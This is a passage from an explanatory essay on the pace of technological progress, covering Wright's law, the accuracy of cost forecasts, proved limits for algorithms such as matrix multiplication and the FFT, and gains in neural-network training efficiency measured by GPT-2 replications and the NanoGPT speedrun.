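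Eight of Sempere's technologies also appear in AI Impacts' study, so some of the quick judgements can be checked against detailed data. Sempere had rated seven of the eight as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts found jumps in three. If the same proportion held for all 12 of Sempere's big jumps, about five would be confirmed, or 10% of the list. That is close to Sempere's own guess, though eight cases are very few. The Wikipedia list is also biased, because its editors chose technologies that became important, and a sudden jump probably helps a technology become famous. Neither review includes many inventions that failed.

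*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) analysed 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks, including AI benchmarks, programming contests, Formula 1 racing and the search for better superconductors. New records, meaning attempts that beat all earlier ones, came in bursts separated by long gaps. The longer a task had gone without a new record, the longer the next one was likely to take. Yin and Wang's explanation is that people occasionally start again with a completely new design, but mostly improve one part of the best existing design at a time. Each success gives them a new part to work on, so successes cluster. This is consistent with Korzekwa's observation that improvement speeds up after a breakthrough, but Yin and Wang counted how often records were broken, not by how much.

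M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) measured the size of the steps in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, using 1.74 million catalogue entries for electronic components. For 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they looked for years in which the best products improved by more than about 26%. Of these spurts, 77.8% lasted only one year. In three-year periods that began with a spurt, the first year accounted for an average of 79.3% of the improvement, although starting the count in a good year necessarily raises that share. Progress in electronics is therefore uneven from year to year. But a 26% step is tiny compared with the jump to nuclear weapons, and many such steps can add up to a trend that looks smooth over decades.

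### Wright's law

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright found a regular pattern in the cost of making aeroplanes. Each time the total number ever built doubled, the cost of building one fell by the same percentage. This relationship, known as *Wright's law* or the experience curve, is

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−α),

where C(n) is the cost of the nth unit and α measures how fast costs fall. Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−α). According to McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, a typical value of this factor is 0.8, a cut of 20% per doubling, which corresponds to an α of about 0.32.

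Suppose a company has made 100 machines, the latest of which cost $1,000, and the cost falls by 20% each time cumulative output doubles. After ten doublings, the company has made 102,400 machines and the cost has fallen to $1,000 × 0.8¹⁰, or about $107. Cutting the cost roughly ninefold therefore took a thousandfold increase in cumulative output, and another ninefold cut would take another thousandfold increase.

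Early doublings of total output can come quickly because the total is still small. If the company makes 100 machines every year, the first doubling takes one year and the tenth takes 512. If its annual output instead grows by 41% a year, each doubling takes about two years, and costs fall steadily for as long as the growth lasts. Under Wright's law, therefore, gains come fast at first and then slow down only when production does not keep growing exponentially.

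Costs that fall by a fixed percentage each *year* follow what economists call a generalised Moore's law, after Gordon Moore's forecast for computer chips. This law is hard to tell apart from Wright's law when production grows exponentially. If costs fall at a rate μ and cumulative production grows at a rate g, Wright's α equals μ/g. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated all three numbers for solar panels. Costs fell at a rate of 0.121 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.318, so μ/g is 0.38, which matches the α they measured. An α of 0.38 means that costs fall by 23% each time cumulative production doubles.

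In the same data, costs fell by about 44% per doubling for transistors, 13% for primary aluminium and 5% for wind turbines. The typical figure of 20% is therefore a poor guide to any one technology.

### How well cost curves predict

A curve that fits past costs may still be useless for forecasting. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas on 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past date, then compared its forecasts with the actual later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based only on annual production, which captures economies of scale but not accumulated experience, did worse in short-range forecasts. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

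Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how quickly such forecasts become unreliable. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady downward drift, so that a good or bad year permanently shifts the path. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error grows roughly in proportion to

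τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from accumulated random shocks, and the second from error in the estimated drift. If the drift is estimated from five yearly changes, the formula gives 10 for a five-year forecast and 100 for a twenty-year one. The typical error is the square root of these values, so it is about three times as large for the longer forecast. The errors in more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies matched this pattern well. Actual progress was slightly slower than predicted at the longest ranges, but the difference was not statistically significant for forecasts of up to 11 years.

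Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly. One was nuclear electricity in the United States, which had become two or three times as expensive since the 1950s. Solar panels, which came into use at about the same time, fell in price by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. The tests therefore show that costs already falling tend to keep falling, but not that a new technology's costs will start to fall. Lafond and colleagues used 51 of the same technologies and acknowledge that the sample is not representative, because the database drew on experience curves that other researchers had already published.

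They also found that Wright's law beat Moore's law only slightly, even though they gave Wright's law the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Baumgärtner and Farmer still regard the choice between the two as open in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026). Either law would probably have served energy planners well. Way, Ives and colleagues point out in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022) that most energy-economy models overestimated the cost of renewable technologies.

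### Why interlocking parts slow improvement

Wright's law describes how costs fall but doesn't explain why they fall much faster for some technologies than for others. McNerney and colleagues derive the difference from how a technology's parts depend on one another.

In the simplest case of their model, a technology has a single part, whose cost lies between 0 and 1. Engineers try new versions at random and keep one only if it is cheaper. Half of all attempts succeed when the cost is 0.5, and one in a hundred when it is 0.01. A success halves the cost on average, so each halving takes about twice as many attempts as the one before. Cost then falls in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, which is Wright's law with α = 1 if each unit produced counts as one attempt.

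Now suppose that changing any part also changes the cost of two others. Engineers have to accept or reject three new costs together, and they accept them only if the total falls. Once all three costs have halved, the chance of finding a better combination is an eighth of what it was (½ × ½ × ½). Each halving therefore takes eight times as many attempts as the last. In general,

α = 1/(γd),

where d is the number of parts that change together and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. In this example γ is 1 and d is 3, so costs fall by about 21% per doubling, close to the typical 20%. The total number of parts doesn't affect the long-run rate, although a technology with more parts takes longer to reach it.

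In most real designs, some parts are more interdependent than others. Engineers can make a part cheaper by changing it directly or by changing another part that affects it, and the change that disturbs the fewest other parts works most often. The part for which even the easiest change disturbs many others becomes a bottleneck, and it makes up more and more of the total cost as everything else gets cheaper. Attempts to improve it rarely succeed, but a success can cut the total sharply, so costs fall in irregular steps. If several parts are equally slow to improve, their steps average out and progress looks smooth.

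The model assumes that engineers search blindly, but real engineers often have a theory to guide them. It also includes no physical limit, so costs can fall towards zero forever. Three interlocking parts would produce the typical 20%, but nobody inferred the number three from real designs. The links in a real machine are difficult to count because the count depends on whether one treats the fuel system, say, as a single part or as hundreds.

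Onshore wind power shows how one part of a technology's cost can limit how far the total falls. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen in almost three decades. If both trends continue, wind electricity will never cost less than about $35 per megawatt-hour. Solar panels and the other costs of building a solar farm have both fallen by about 12% a year. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour by 2050, or $12 to $15 if Wright's law holds and the growth of solar power slows.

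The evidence that first versions are usually poor consists of many examples but no proper count. Most cost curves miss the crude prototypes because they begin only after a product has gone on sale. Fast improvement soon after a breakthrough also seems common, although many cost series decline at a steady rate instead. The evidence that large jumps are uncommon is stronger, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to contain them, and large and robust jumps still accounted for only 14% of the total progress in an average trend.

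## Classical algorithms: proved limits and reruns of old programs

An *algorithm* is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, such as sorting a list. Old algorithms are easier to measure than old machines because textbooks still describe many first versions exactly, so anyone can count their steps or run them on a modern computer. For some problems, mathematicians have also proved that any algorithm needs at least a certain number of steps, a limit as firm as Carnot's limit for heat engines.

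Computer scientists usually describe an algorithm's speed by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. If the steps grow as n², doubling the input quadruples the work. This description leaves out constant factors, so an algorithm that takes n²/2 steps and one that takes 50n² both count as n².

### Matrix multiplication

Matrices are grids of numbers, and computers multiply them constantly. The schoolbook method for two n × n matrices calculates each of the n² entries of the answer separately, using n multiplications per entry, or n³ in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to reuse some of the work between entries. Cutting each matrix into four blocks turns the problem into eight multiplications of smaller matrices. Strassen did it in seven, with some extra additions, and the same method can be applied to each of those seven. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work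 by seven instead of eight, so the work grows as n^2.807 (the exponent is the base-2 logarithm of 7).

Later researchers brought the exponent down to about 2.371. The true minimum is 9/4, though many had expected 2, because any method has to produce all n² entries. OpenAI released a proof on 2 October 2026 that methods can get as close to 9/4 as anyone likes, and another on 24 November that none can beat it (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The second proof works by contradiction. A method that beat 9/4 could be used to shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different, taking it below the minimum size that OpenAI had separately proved.

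The table gives each method's distance from the limit, ignoring constant factors.

| Method | Exponent | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| Strassen (1969) | 2.807 | 13 | 170 | 2,200 |
| Record before autumn 2026 | 2.371 | 1.7 | 3 | 5 |

The schoolbook method's efficiency gap grows with the size of the matrices, whereas Newcomen's engine fell short of its physical limit by a fixed factor.

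The November proof also shows that any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for each size n. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, while the schoolbook method uses a trillion. The schoolbook method is therefore at most 2,000 times worse than the best possible method at that size, though every known method needs far more than 500 million.

### The Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform takes n samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, and calculates how strongly each of n frequencies is present. Each frequency's strength depends on every sample, so following the definition directly takes about n² steps. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which takes about n log n steps, where log n is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1 (about 20 for a million samples). MRI scanners, mobile phones and audio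 software use the FFT.

Researchers didn't know whether the factor of log n was necessary. According to a proof that OpenAI released on the same day as its matrix result, the minimum is n√(log n), apart from arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. Maier (2026) explains the proof in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. For a million samples, √(log n) is about 4.5, so the 1965 method was within a factor of 4.5 of the limit, again ignoring constants. This factor grows slowly with size, from 3.2 for a thousand samples to 5.5 for a billion.

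The direct method of computing a Fourier transform, which follows the definition, is about 220,000 times from the limit at a million samples. Cooley and Tukey's fast Fourier transform (FFT) closed almost all of that gap in a single step, leaving very little room for improvement over the next sixty years. The first working design was therefore terrible if one counts from the direct method, but good if one counts from the FFT.

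The limit also depends on which operations are allowed. OpenAI's proof covers *linear circuits*, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values and the weights can be any numbers. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that n log n steps are necessary if no weight is larger than 1 in absolute value. The FFT is therefore optimal up to a constant factor under Morgenstern's rules. Beating it by more than a constant factor requires larger weights, which can make rounding errors worse on a real computer. Carnot's limit similarly depends on the temperature of the steam.

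### Constant factors

None of the new methods is useful in practice, because of the constant factors that the exponents leave out. Suppose a method multiplies n × n matrices in a million times n^2.25 steps. It beats a method that takes n³ steps only if n is above 100 million, and storing one matrix of that size at eight bytes per entry would take 80,000 terabytes.

The real constants are also very large. OpenAI's October argument showed that methods approaching 9/4 exist without constructing them. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, built one explicitly. Its basic trick gets c + 2 results from c multiplications of polynomials, and repeating the trick often enough gives any exponent above

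(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is 2.367, slightly better than the record that had taken half a century to reach. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows. But Pass calls the algorithm "galactic". Computer scientists use that word for a method that outperforms others only on inputs too large to ever occur.

Earlier record-holders are no more practical. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, could find no working programs that use the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 or its successors. Strassen's method runs on real computers, but at n = 10,000 it saves at most a factor of six over the schoolbook method, and less once its extra additions are counted. The proved gap at that size is a factor of about 1,000, and no one has closed more than a factor of six of it in practice.

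The first improvements on the FFT were even further from practical use. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called the version OpenAI had recently posted faster only "in some VERY theoretical sense". Online contributors then refined it, and Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, lowered the power of the logarithm from 1 to 0.99698. For a million samples this saves less than 1%, before counting constant factors. Their construction raises a basic building block to the 11,640th power, and some of the resulting pieces act on 20^11,640 coordinates at once. That number has more than 15,000 digits, so no computer could hold an input large enough to use them.

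The November method could in principle save a factor of four or five on a million samples, but OpenAI published no program or constants for it. Maier also points out that the linear-circuit model doesn't count data movement, which takes up most of the running time of a real FFT.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

For many problems, nobody knows the fewest steps a solution requires. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of n places in a network, and the textbook methods take about n³ steps. Decades of work had produced only small savings that never changed the exponents. Computer scientists therefore adopted the working hypothesis that no algorithm could lower these exponents, and used it to explain why progress on dozens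 of other problems also seemed to have stalled.

The 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses are both false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) builds on an algorithm that the AI model Claude discovered, and solves 3SUM in n^1.9992 steps and all-pairs shortest paths in n^2.9995. For 3SUM on a list of a million numbers, this saves about 1% compared with n^2 steps, even if the new method has no overhead. The saving would reach a factor of two only for lists of around 10^376 numbers.

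The result is little evidence of how good the textbook method is, because the lower bound is so weak. A 3SUM algorithm has to read all n numbers, but nobody has proved that algorithms in general need to do much more than that. For a million numbers, the textbook method could be 1% slower than the best possible or nearly a million times slower. Earlier proofs that shortest paths need n³ steps covered only algorithms restricted to certain operations. Alman and Vassilevska Williams got around those proofs by converting the problem into counting triangles in a network without distances, so they could use fast matrix multiplication.

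Experts misjudged these limits in both directions. Most researchers thought the n² running time for 3SUM couldn't be improved. Harvey (2026) writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that multiplying two n-digit numbers in n log n steps "was widely believed to be optimal" too. OpenAI released a slightly faster method in autumn 2026. But researchers in the same field expected matrix multiplication to have much more room for improvement than it does.

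### How typical large improvements are

Matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform are famous partly because people found better algorithms for them. For a fairer sample, Sherry and Thompson took every problem that at least one of 57 textbooks treated as important. They traced the history of the resulting 113 problems through more than 1,137 research papers. Textbook authors still favour problems that researchers care about, but they don't select problems because the algorithms improved.

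Just under half of the 113 problems had hardly improved since their first algorithm, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. For most of that 14%, the first algorithm took exponential time, meaning that each small addition to the input multiplies the work, but a later algorithm did not. The average problem had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, so progress usually came in a few big steps, whereas hardware got faster every year.

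Algorithms for choosing the order in which to multiply a chain of matrices are among the most improved. The order changes the amount of work but not the answer. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu 2021) gives an example with three matrices in which one order takes 432 multiplications and the other 280. The obvious first algorithm checks every order, and 20 matrices have nearly 1.8 billion. In 1973 Sadashiva Godbole used a method that builds up the solution from shorter chains and takes about n³ steps for n matrices, or 8,000 for 20. By 1982 T. C. Hu and M. T. Shing had reduced this to n log n, or about 86, and others later proved that no algorithm's step count can grow more slowly. Ignoring constants, the first algorithm needs some 20 million times as many steps as the limit for a chain of 20.

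Sherry and Thompson also checked whether faster algorithms tend to have larger constants, as fast matrix multiplication does. They reconstructed the full step counts of the first and last algorithms for 65% of the problems, and including the constants barely changed the improvements. Matrix multiplication therefore seems to be unusual, but the remaining 35% may contain more cases like it, because the steps of complicated algorithms are harder to count.

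About a third of the known problems got a better algorithm in the 1970s, but only 7% did in the 2010s. To find out why progress had slowed, Liu looked for proved limits on the same 113 problems. For 64% of them, the best algorithm was already optimal apart from constant factors, and for another 15% it was within a factor smaller than n of optimal. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) more cautiously puts the optimal share at around half. Some of Liu's limits depend on unproved conjectures. For instance, the standard n² method for counting the edits that turn one text into another is optimal only if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. That hypothesis still stands so far in 2026, but limits that relied on the 3SUM or shortest-path hypotheses are no longer supported.

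Sorting shows how close to the limit an early algorithm can be. A list of n items can be in n! different orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and each comparison of two items can at best halve the number of orders still possible. Sorting a million items therefore takes at least 18.49 million comparisons. Merge sort, which John von Neumann described in 1945, at the start of electronic computing, never needs more than 18.95 million, which is within 3% of the limit. Both figures include constant factors.

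Memory use has improved less often than speed. In *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) report that for nearly 80% of the problems in an expanded list of 118, no later algorithm has reduced memory use by more than a constant factor. They suggest that either memory savings are harder to find or the first algorithm was more often optimal.

All these counts are for exact answers. If an approximate answer is enough, the limit can be very different. Finding the shortest round trip through 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, while an approximate algorithm can find a route through 100,000 stops in minutes, guaranteed to be at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. But Li and colleagues find that approximation has brought a significant speed-up for only about 20% of the problems.

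### Old and new programs on the same machine

Many important programs rely on rules of thumb that usually work, so the number of steps they take in the worst case is a poor guide to how they perform in practice. Programs for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), called solvers, are an example. They determine whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's n variables makes the formula true. The best worst-case guarantee for the general problem is still essentially the 2^n steps needed to try every assignment. But solvers have become far better at the formulas that people actually want to solve, such as those that engineers use to check chip designs.

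Researchers measure this kind of progress by running old and new programs on the same machine, and the method also works for neural network training. The rerun shows how much users gained on a particular set of tasks. Like any comparison with the best version so far, it gives a lower bound on the efficiency gap but no upper bound.

In 2020 Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran 20-year-old SAT solvers on new computers and new solvers on 20-year-old computers (*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*). The new solvers on old hardware did at least as well as the old solvers on new hardware, so two decades of better algorithms had improved SAT solving at least as much as two decades of better machines.

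The largest gain comes from integer programming, which finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft assigned to a route. Commercial solvers for these problems have distinct versions, so they are easy to compare. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that their speed on fixed hardware doubled every 13 months for 21 years, which is about 19 doublings, or a factor of more than 500,000. Hardware improved by a factor of about 1,500 over the same period.

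The true figure may be even higher, since the test stopped every run after 30,000 seconds. An old solver that would have needed a year was therefore recorded as needing about eight hours. But this is not a typical case, since according to the paper it is the fastest known progress in any related field. The test problems came from universities and companies over the same 21 years, and the solvers' developers had probably tuned their programs on many problems like them.

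A 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology gave a similar example. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, which is 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The council concluded that algorithms had often improved far more than hardware. Sherry and Thompson object that the council generalised from a single kind of problem. In their own survey, algorithms for most problems of moderate size improved more slowly than hardware.

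In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue became the first machine to beat a reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke investigated how small a computer could have done this with better software, by limiting how much the chess program Stockfish 8 could calculate per move. Stockfish's rating was 3,400 on modern hardware and about 3,000 with the computing power of an ordinary 1997 PC. It dropped to Kasparov's level, around 2,850, only at the speed of a 1994 desktop computer.

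Hippke estimates that better algorithms improved performance as much as a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power would have. Deep Blue, a first working design, was therefore far from optimal. But Stockfish 8 came out 19 years after Deep Blue's 1997 match, so the test doesn't show how large the software overhang was at the time.

### Grace's six domains

Grace's 2013 study covered SAT solvers, board games, factoring large numbers, physical simulation, optimisation and machine learning. Most of its figures combine competition results, records and published speed-ups with estimates of hardware's contribution, and few come from clean reruns of old programs. Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and that they mostly arrived in small steps that looked smooth over several years.

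Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and hardware accounted for around half of that. Go programs improved by about one stone (the game's unit of handicap) a year, and hardware again seemed to account for roughly half. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades. Computing power increased ten-thousandfold in that time, and Grace couldn't separate its contribution from that of better methods.

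The measured rate of progress in SAT solving depends heavily on the choice of test problems. In competitions, solvers improved by only 5% to 15% a year, depending on the type of problem. Studies that picked their test problems afterwards found much faster progress. The integer programming figures have a similar bias, because those solvers, which roughly doubled in speed each year, attracted attention for having improved so much. The competition figures are therefore probably a better guide to ordinary progress than the factor of 500,000.

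### How much depends on hardware and problem size

A better algorithm usually helps more on a larger problem, so the same history can look like slow or fast progress. For one task in Sherry and Thompson's survey, finding the stored item most similar to a given one, the total improvement was 15-fold for 100 items and about 4 million-fold for 100 million. Across the whole survey, the share of problems that improved faster than hardware depended strongly on size:

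| Input size | Typical (median) improvement per year | Problems that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Early programmers worked with small inputs because their machines couldn't hold larger ones. On those inputs, the first algorithm was often not much worse than its successors. The gap between them looks huge today partly because better hardware made large problems possible.

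Hardware also affects which algorithms researchers find. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that in linear programming, which is integer programming without the whole-number requirement, more computing power let researchers implement more advanced algorithms as well as solve larger models. A post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, suggests that this happens generally, because there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of which are hard to explore until computers get faster. That would explain why algorithms and hardware have so often improved at similar rates. It would also mean that a rerun on fixed hardware overstates how much programmers could have achieved without faster machines, because they used those machines to find and test the better algorithms.

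## Training newer models to match an older model's score

Researchers can compare old and new neural networks, as they do with chess programs and solvers, but they first have to choose a target score. This is because a neural network gets only some answers right and usually improves the longer it trains. Researchers take a score that an early system reached, train newer models on the same task, and stop each one as soon as it reaches that score. The efficiency gap is the early system's training compute divided by the lowest training compute among the newer models.

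The measured improvement depends heavily on whether one counts training compute, time on a particular machine, or money. Training compute isolates the effect of better methods. Time also depends on how well a program keeps the chips busy, and money depends on hardware prices as well. For example, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reports that the training compute needed to match ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, fell tenfold in four years. In DawnBench, a public contest with the same target, the price of a training run fell 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60.

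### Image recognition, translation and games

In 2012 a network called AlexNet labelled photographs better than any earlier program and started the current wave of interest in neural networks. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much computation it took to train later networks to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The target was 79.1%, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses.

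A network trains by going through the same 1.28 million photographs again and again. Its training compute is therefore proportional to the number of passes multiplied by the operations per photograph. AlexNet needed 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations each. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion, so the gain was

(90 × 0.77) ÷ (4 × 0.39) ≈ 44.

Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months. Computer chips improving at the rate of Moore's law would have become about 11 times better over the same seven years.

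| Network | Year | Passes | Billion operations per photograph | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

The table leaves out newer networks that were worse by this measure. VGG-11, from 2014, ended up more accurate than AlexNet but needed 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's score. Designers usually aim for the best final accuracy rather than the least compute needed to reach a lower score. Hernandez and Brown doubled ResNet-50's efficiency simply by shrinking it to suit the easier target.

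The factor of 44 also depends on small decisions about training. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and the last 28 passes added only 0.3 percentage points. If its creators had stopped at 62, the measured gain would have been a factor of 30. Hernandez and Brown also changed the training of the newer networks so that the size of the adjustments shrank gradually instead of suddenly. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four but hardly changed the networks' final accuracy.

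Training efficiency improved faster in machine translation. In 2017, the Transformer, the network design that replaced the LSTM for language, matched the score of Seq2Seq, a 2014 translation system, with 61 times less compute. Training Seq2Seq took 4.0 × 10^19 operations. A full Transformer training run took 3.3 × 10^18, and the model passed Seq2Seq's score about a fifth of the way through.

For the board game Go, AlphaZero needed one-eighth of the compute that AlphaGo Zero had needed a year earlier. OpenAI retrained its program for the video game Dota 2 with one-fifth of the compute, two months after the original had played its big match. Some of that saving came from training only on the final version of the game, whereas the original program had to adapt to rule changes about every two weeks during its ten months of training.

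### The cost of training GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019. Its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Training it used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has since tried to match GPT-2 as cheaply as possible. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) describes a run that cost $73.

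| Date | Training run | Cost | Fall since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original | $43,000 | |
| 2024 | Karpathy's replication | $672 | 64-fold |
| January 2026 | nanochat, 3.04 hours | $73 | 590-fold |
| March 2026 | nanochat, 2.02 hours | $48 | 900-fold |

The March figure comes from the leaderboard of *nanochat*, Karpathy's small program for training language models, and is based on a rental price of $24 an hour for eight Nvidia H100 chips. The two 2026 runs had to beat GPT-2's average on 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Karpathy had judged the 2024 replication by a single test, HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage. The series therefore uses two different targets, both set by GPT-2's performance.

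Cheaper hardware explains part of the fall, and Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, offers a rough guess at the rest. It divides the 600-fold fall up to January 2026 into 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for code optimization and 8 for better data. These factors multiply:

6 × 5 = 30, then 30 × 2.5 = 75, then 75 × 8 = 600.

The hardware factor of 6.3 comes from assuming that a dollar bought 30% more operations each year for seven years. Learning methods include the layout of the network and the *optimizer*, the rule that adjusts the parameters after each batch of text. Code optimization means running a given training method faster on a given chip. Byrnes argues that these speedups can't keep compounding for long, because a program can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity or store a number in less than one bit.

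Data is the largest factor. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat's January run used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text. Training on that kind of text probably raises scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The nanochat leaderboard supports the idea that data matters, since switching to another dataset in March cut training time by 27%, while the previous two improvements together had cut it by only 9%.

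Byrnes chose the factors to fit the total and didn't check the split in detail, so some of them could easily be wrong. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) compared the rental price of Google's 2019 chips with that of an H100 in 2024 and found that the cost of an operation had fallen about tenfold. If hardware accounts for a factor of 10 rather than 6, software and data together account for 60 rather than 100.

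Gundlach also doubts that better text explains most of the data factor. GPT-2 probably processed about 100 billion *tokens* (words and word fragments), but OpenAI's dataset was small, so the company trained the model on the same text roughly ten times. Karpathy's 2024 replication needed fewer than 30 billion tokens of mostly unrepeated text. OpenAI could have closed much of that gap in 2019 by collecting more pages of the same quality. Gundlach estimates that better text alone made training two to four times as efficient.

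These numbers bear on an old disagreement about machine learning. One view, which Byrnes loosely associates with Paul Christiano, is that people who try to do something with machine learning soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other is that they miss improvements worth several orders of magnitude, which take thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes thinks the history of language models favours the first view, because learning methods and code optimization together contributed only a 12.5-fold improvement in seven years.

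That argument depends on leaving out improvements in training data. Better data counts towards a software overhang even though it isn't a better algorithm, because a developer who had it in 2019 could have trained GPT-2 more cheaply on the same chips. The argument also starts from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so the figure of 12.5 excludes whatever the Transformer design had contributed. Byrnes considers the case weak evidence either way.

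### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best-documented series comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest. Contestants use eight H100s to train a language model on a fixed collection of web text until it predicts unseen text well enough. The main track starts from GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and sets a target *loss* of 3.28. At that loss, the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely ones. The fastest contestant to reach the target holds the record and must publish the code.

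| Date | Record | Speed-up since the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes | 15-fold |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19-fold |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds | 31-fold |
| Before 28 October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68-fold |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | 400-fold |

The NanoGPT speedrun record fell by another 20% in the three months from July 2025, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes. Contestants had already applied a long list of improvements by then, and the record had stayed near three minutes through the first half of the year, so progress had looked as if it might be ending.

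Gundlach analysed the contest when the speedup had reached about 30-fold. Nearly all of the gain came from using fewer operations. Running the same operations faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1, partly because the 45-minute program, which Karpathy wrote in 2024, already used its chips well.

A 30-fold gain in two years would be more than fivefold a year, but Gundlach spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives only about 1.6-fold a year, because the first contestants were mostly catching up with published research. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the first 77 records in April and reached a similar conclusion. Ideas contestants took directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, ideas they adapted gave 3.0-fold, and ideas they invented gave 1.6-fold. Only one of the first 20 records relied on an original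 idea, compared with a third of the later ones.

The optimizer Muon was the original idea in the early records. Developers have since used it to train much larger models, including the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Most of the speed-up came from more ordinary work. METR attributes 21-fold of the 31-fold total to changes that needed little or moderate expertise. One contestant gained 30% by switching to a newly released software component for *attention*, the part of a Transformer that relates each token to earlier ones.

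Estimates going back to 2019 are much less certain. METR cites Parker Whitfill's calculation that training to GPT-2's level had become 707 times faster on fixed hardware. Whitfill and Gundlach agree that the number of operations fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or roughly 30-fold in total. Whitfill's figure implies that today's programs also carry out each operation over 20 times faster, partly by using less precise numbers. Gundlach's comparison of GPT-2's original cost with the $672 replication implies a speedup per operation of only about two times, although nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how much compute the original run used.

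### Two records that broke the pattern

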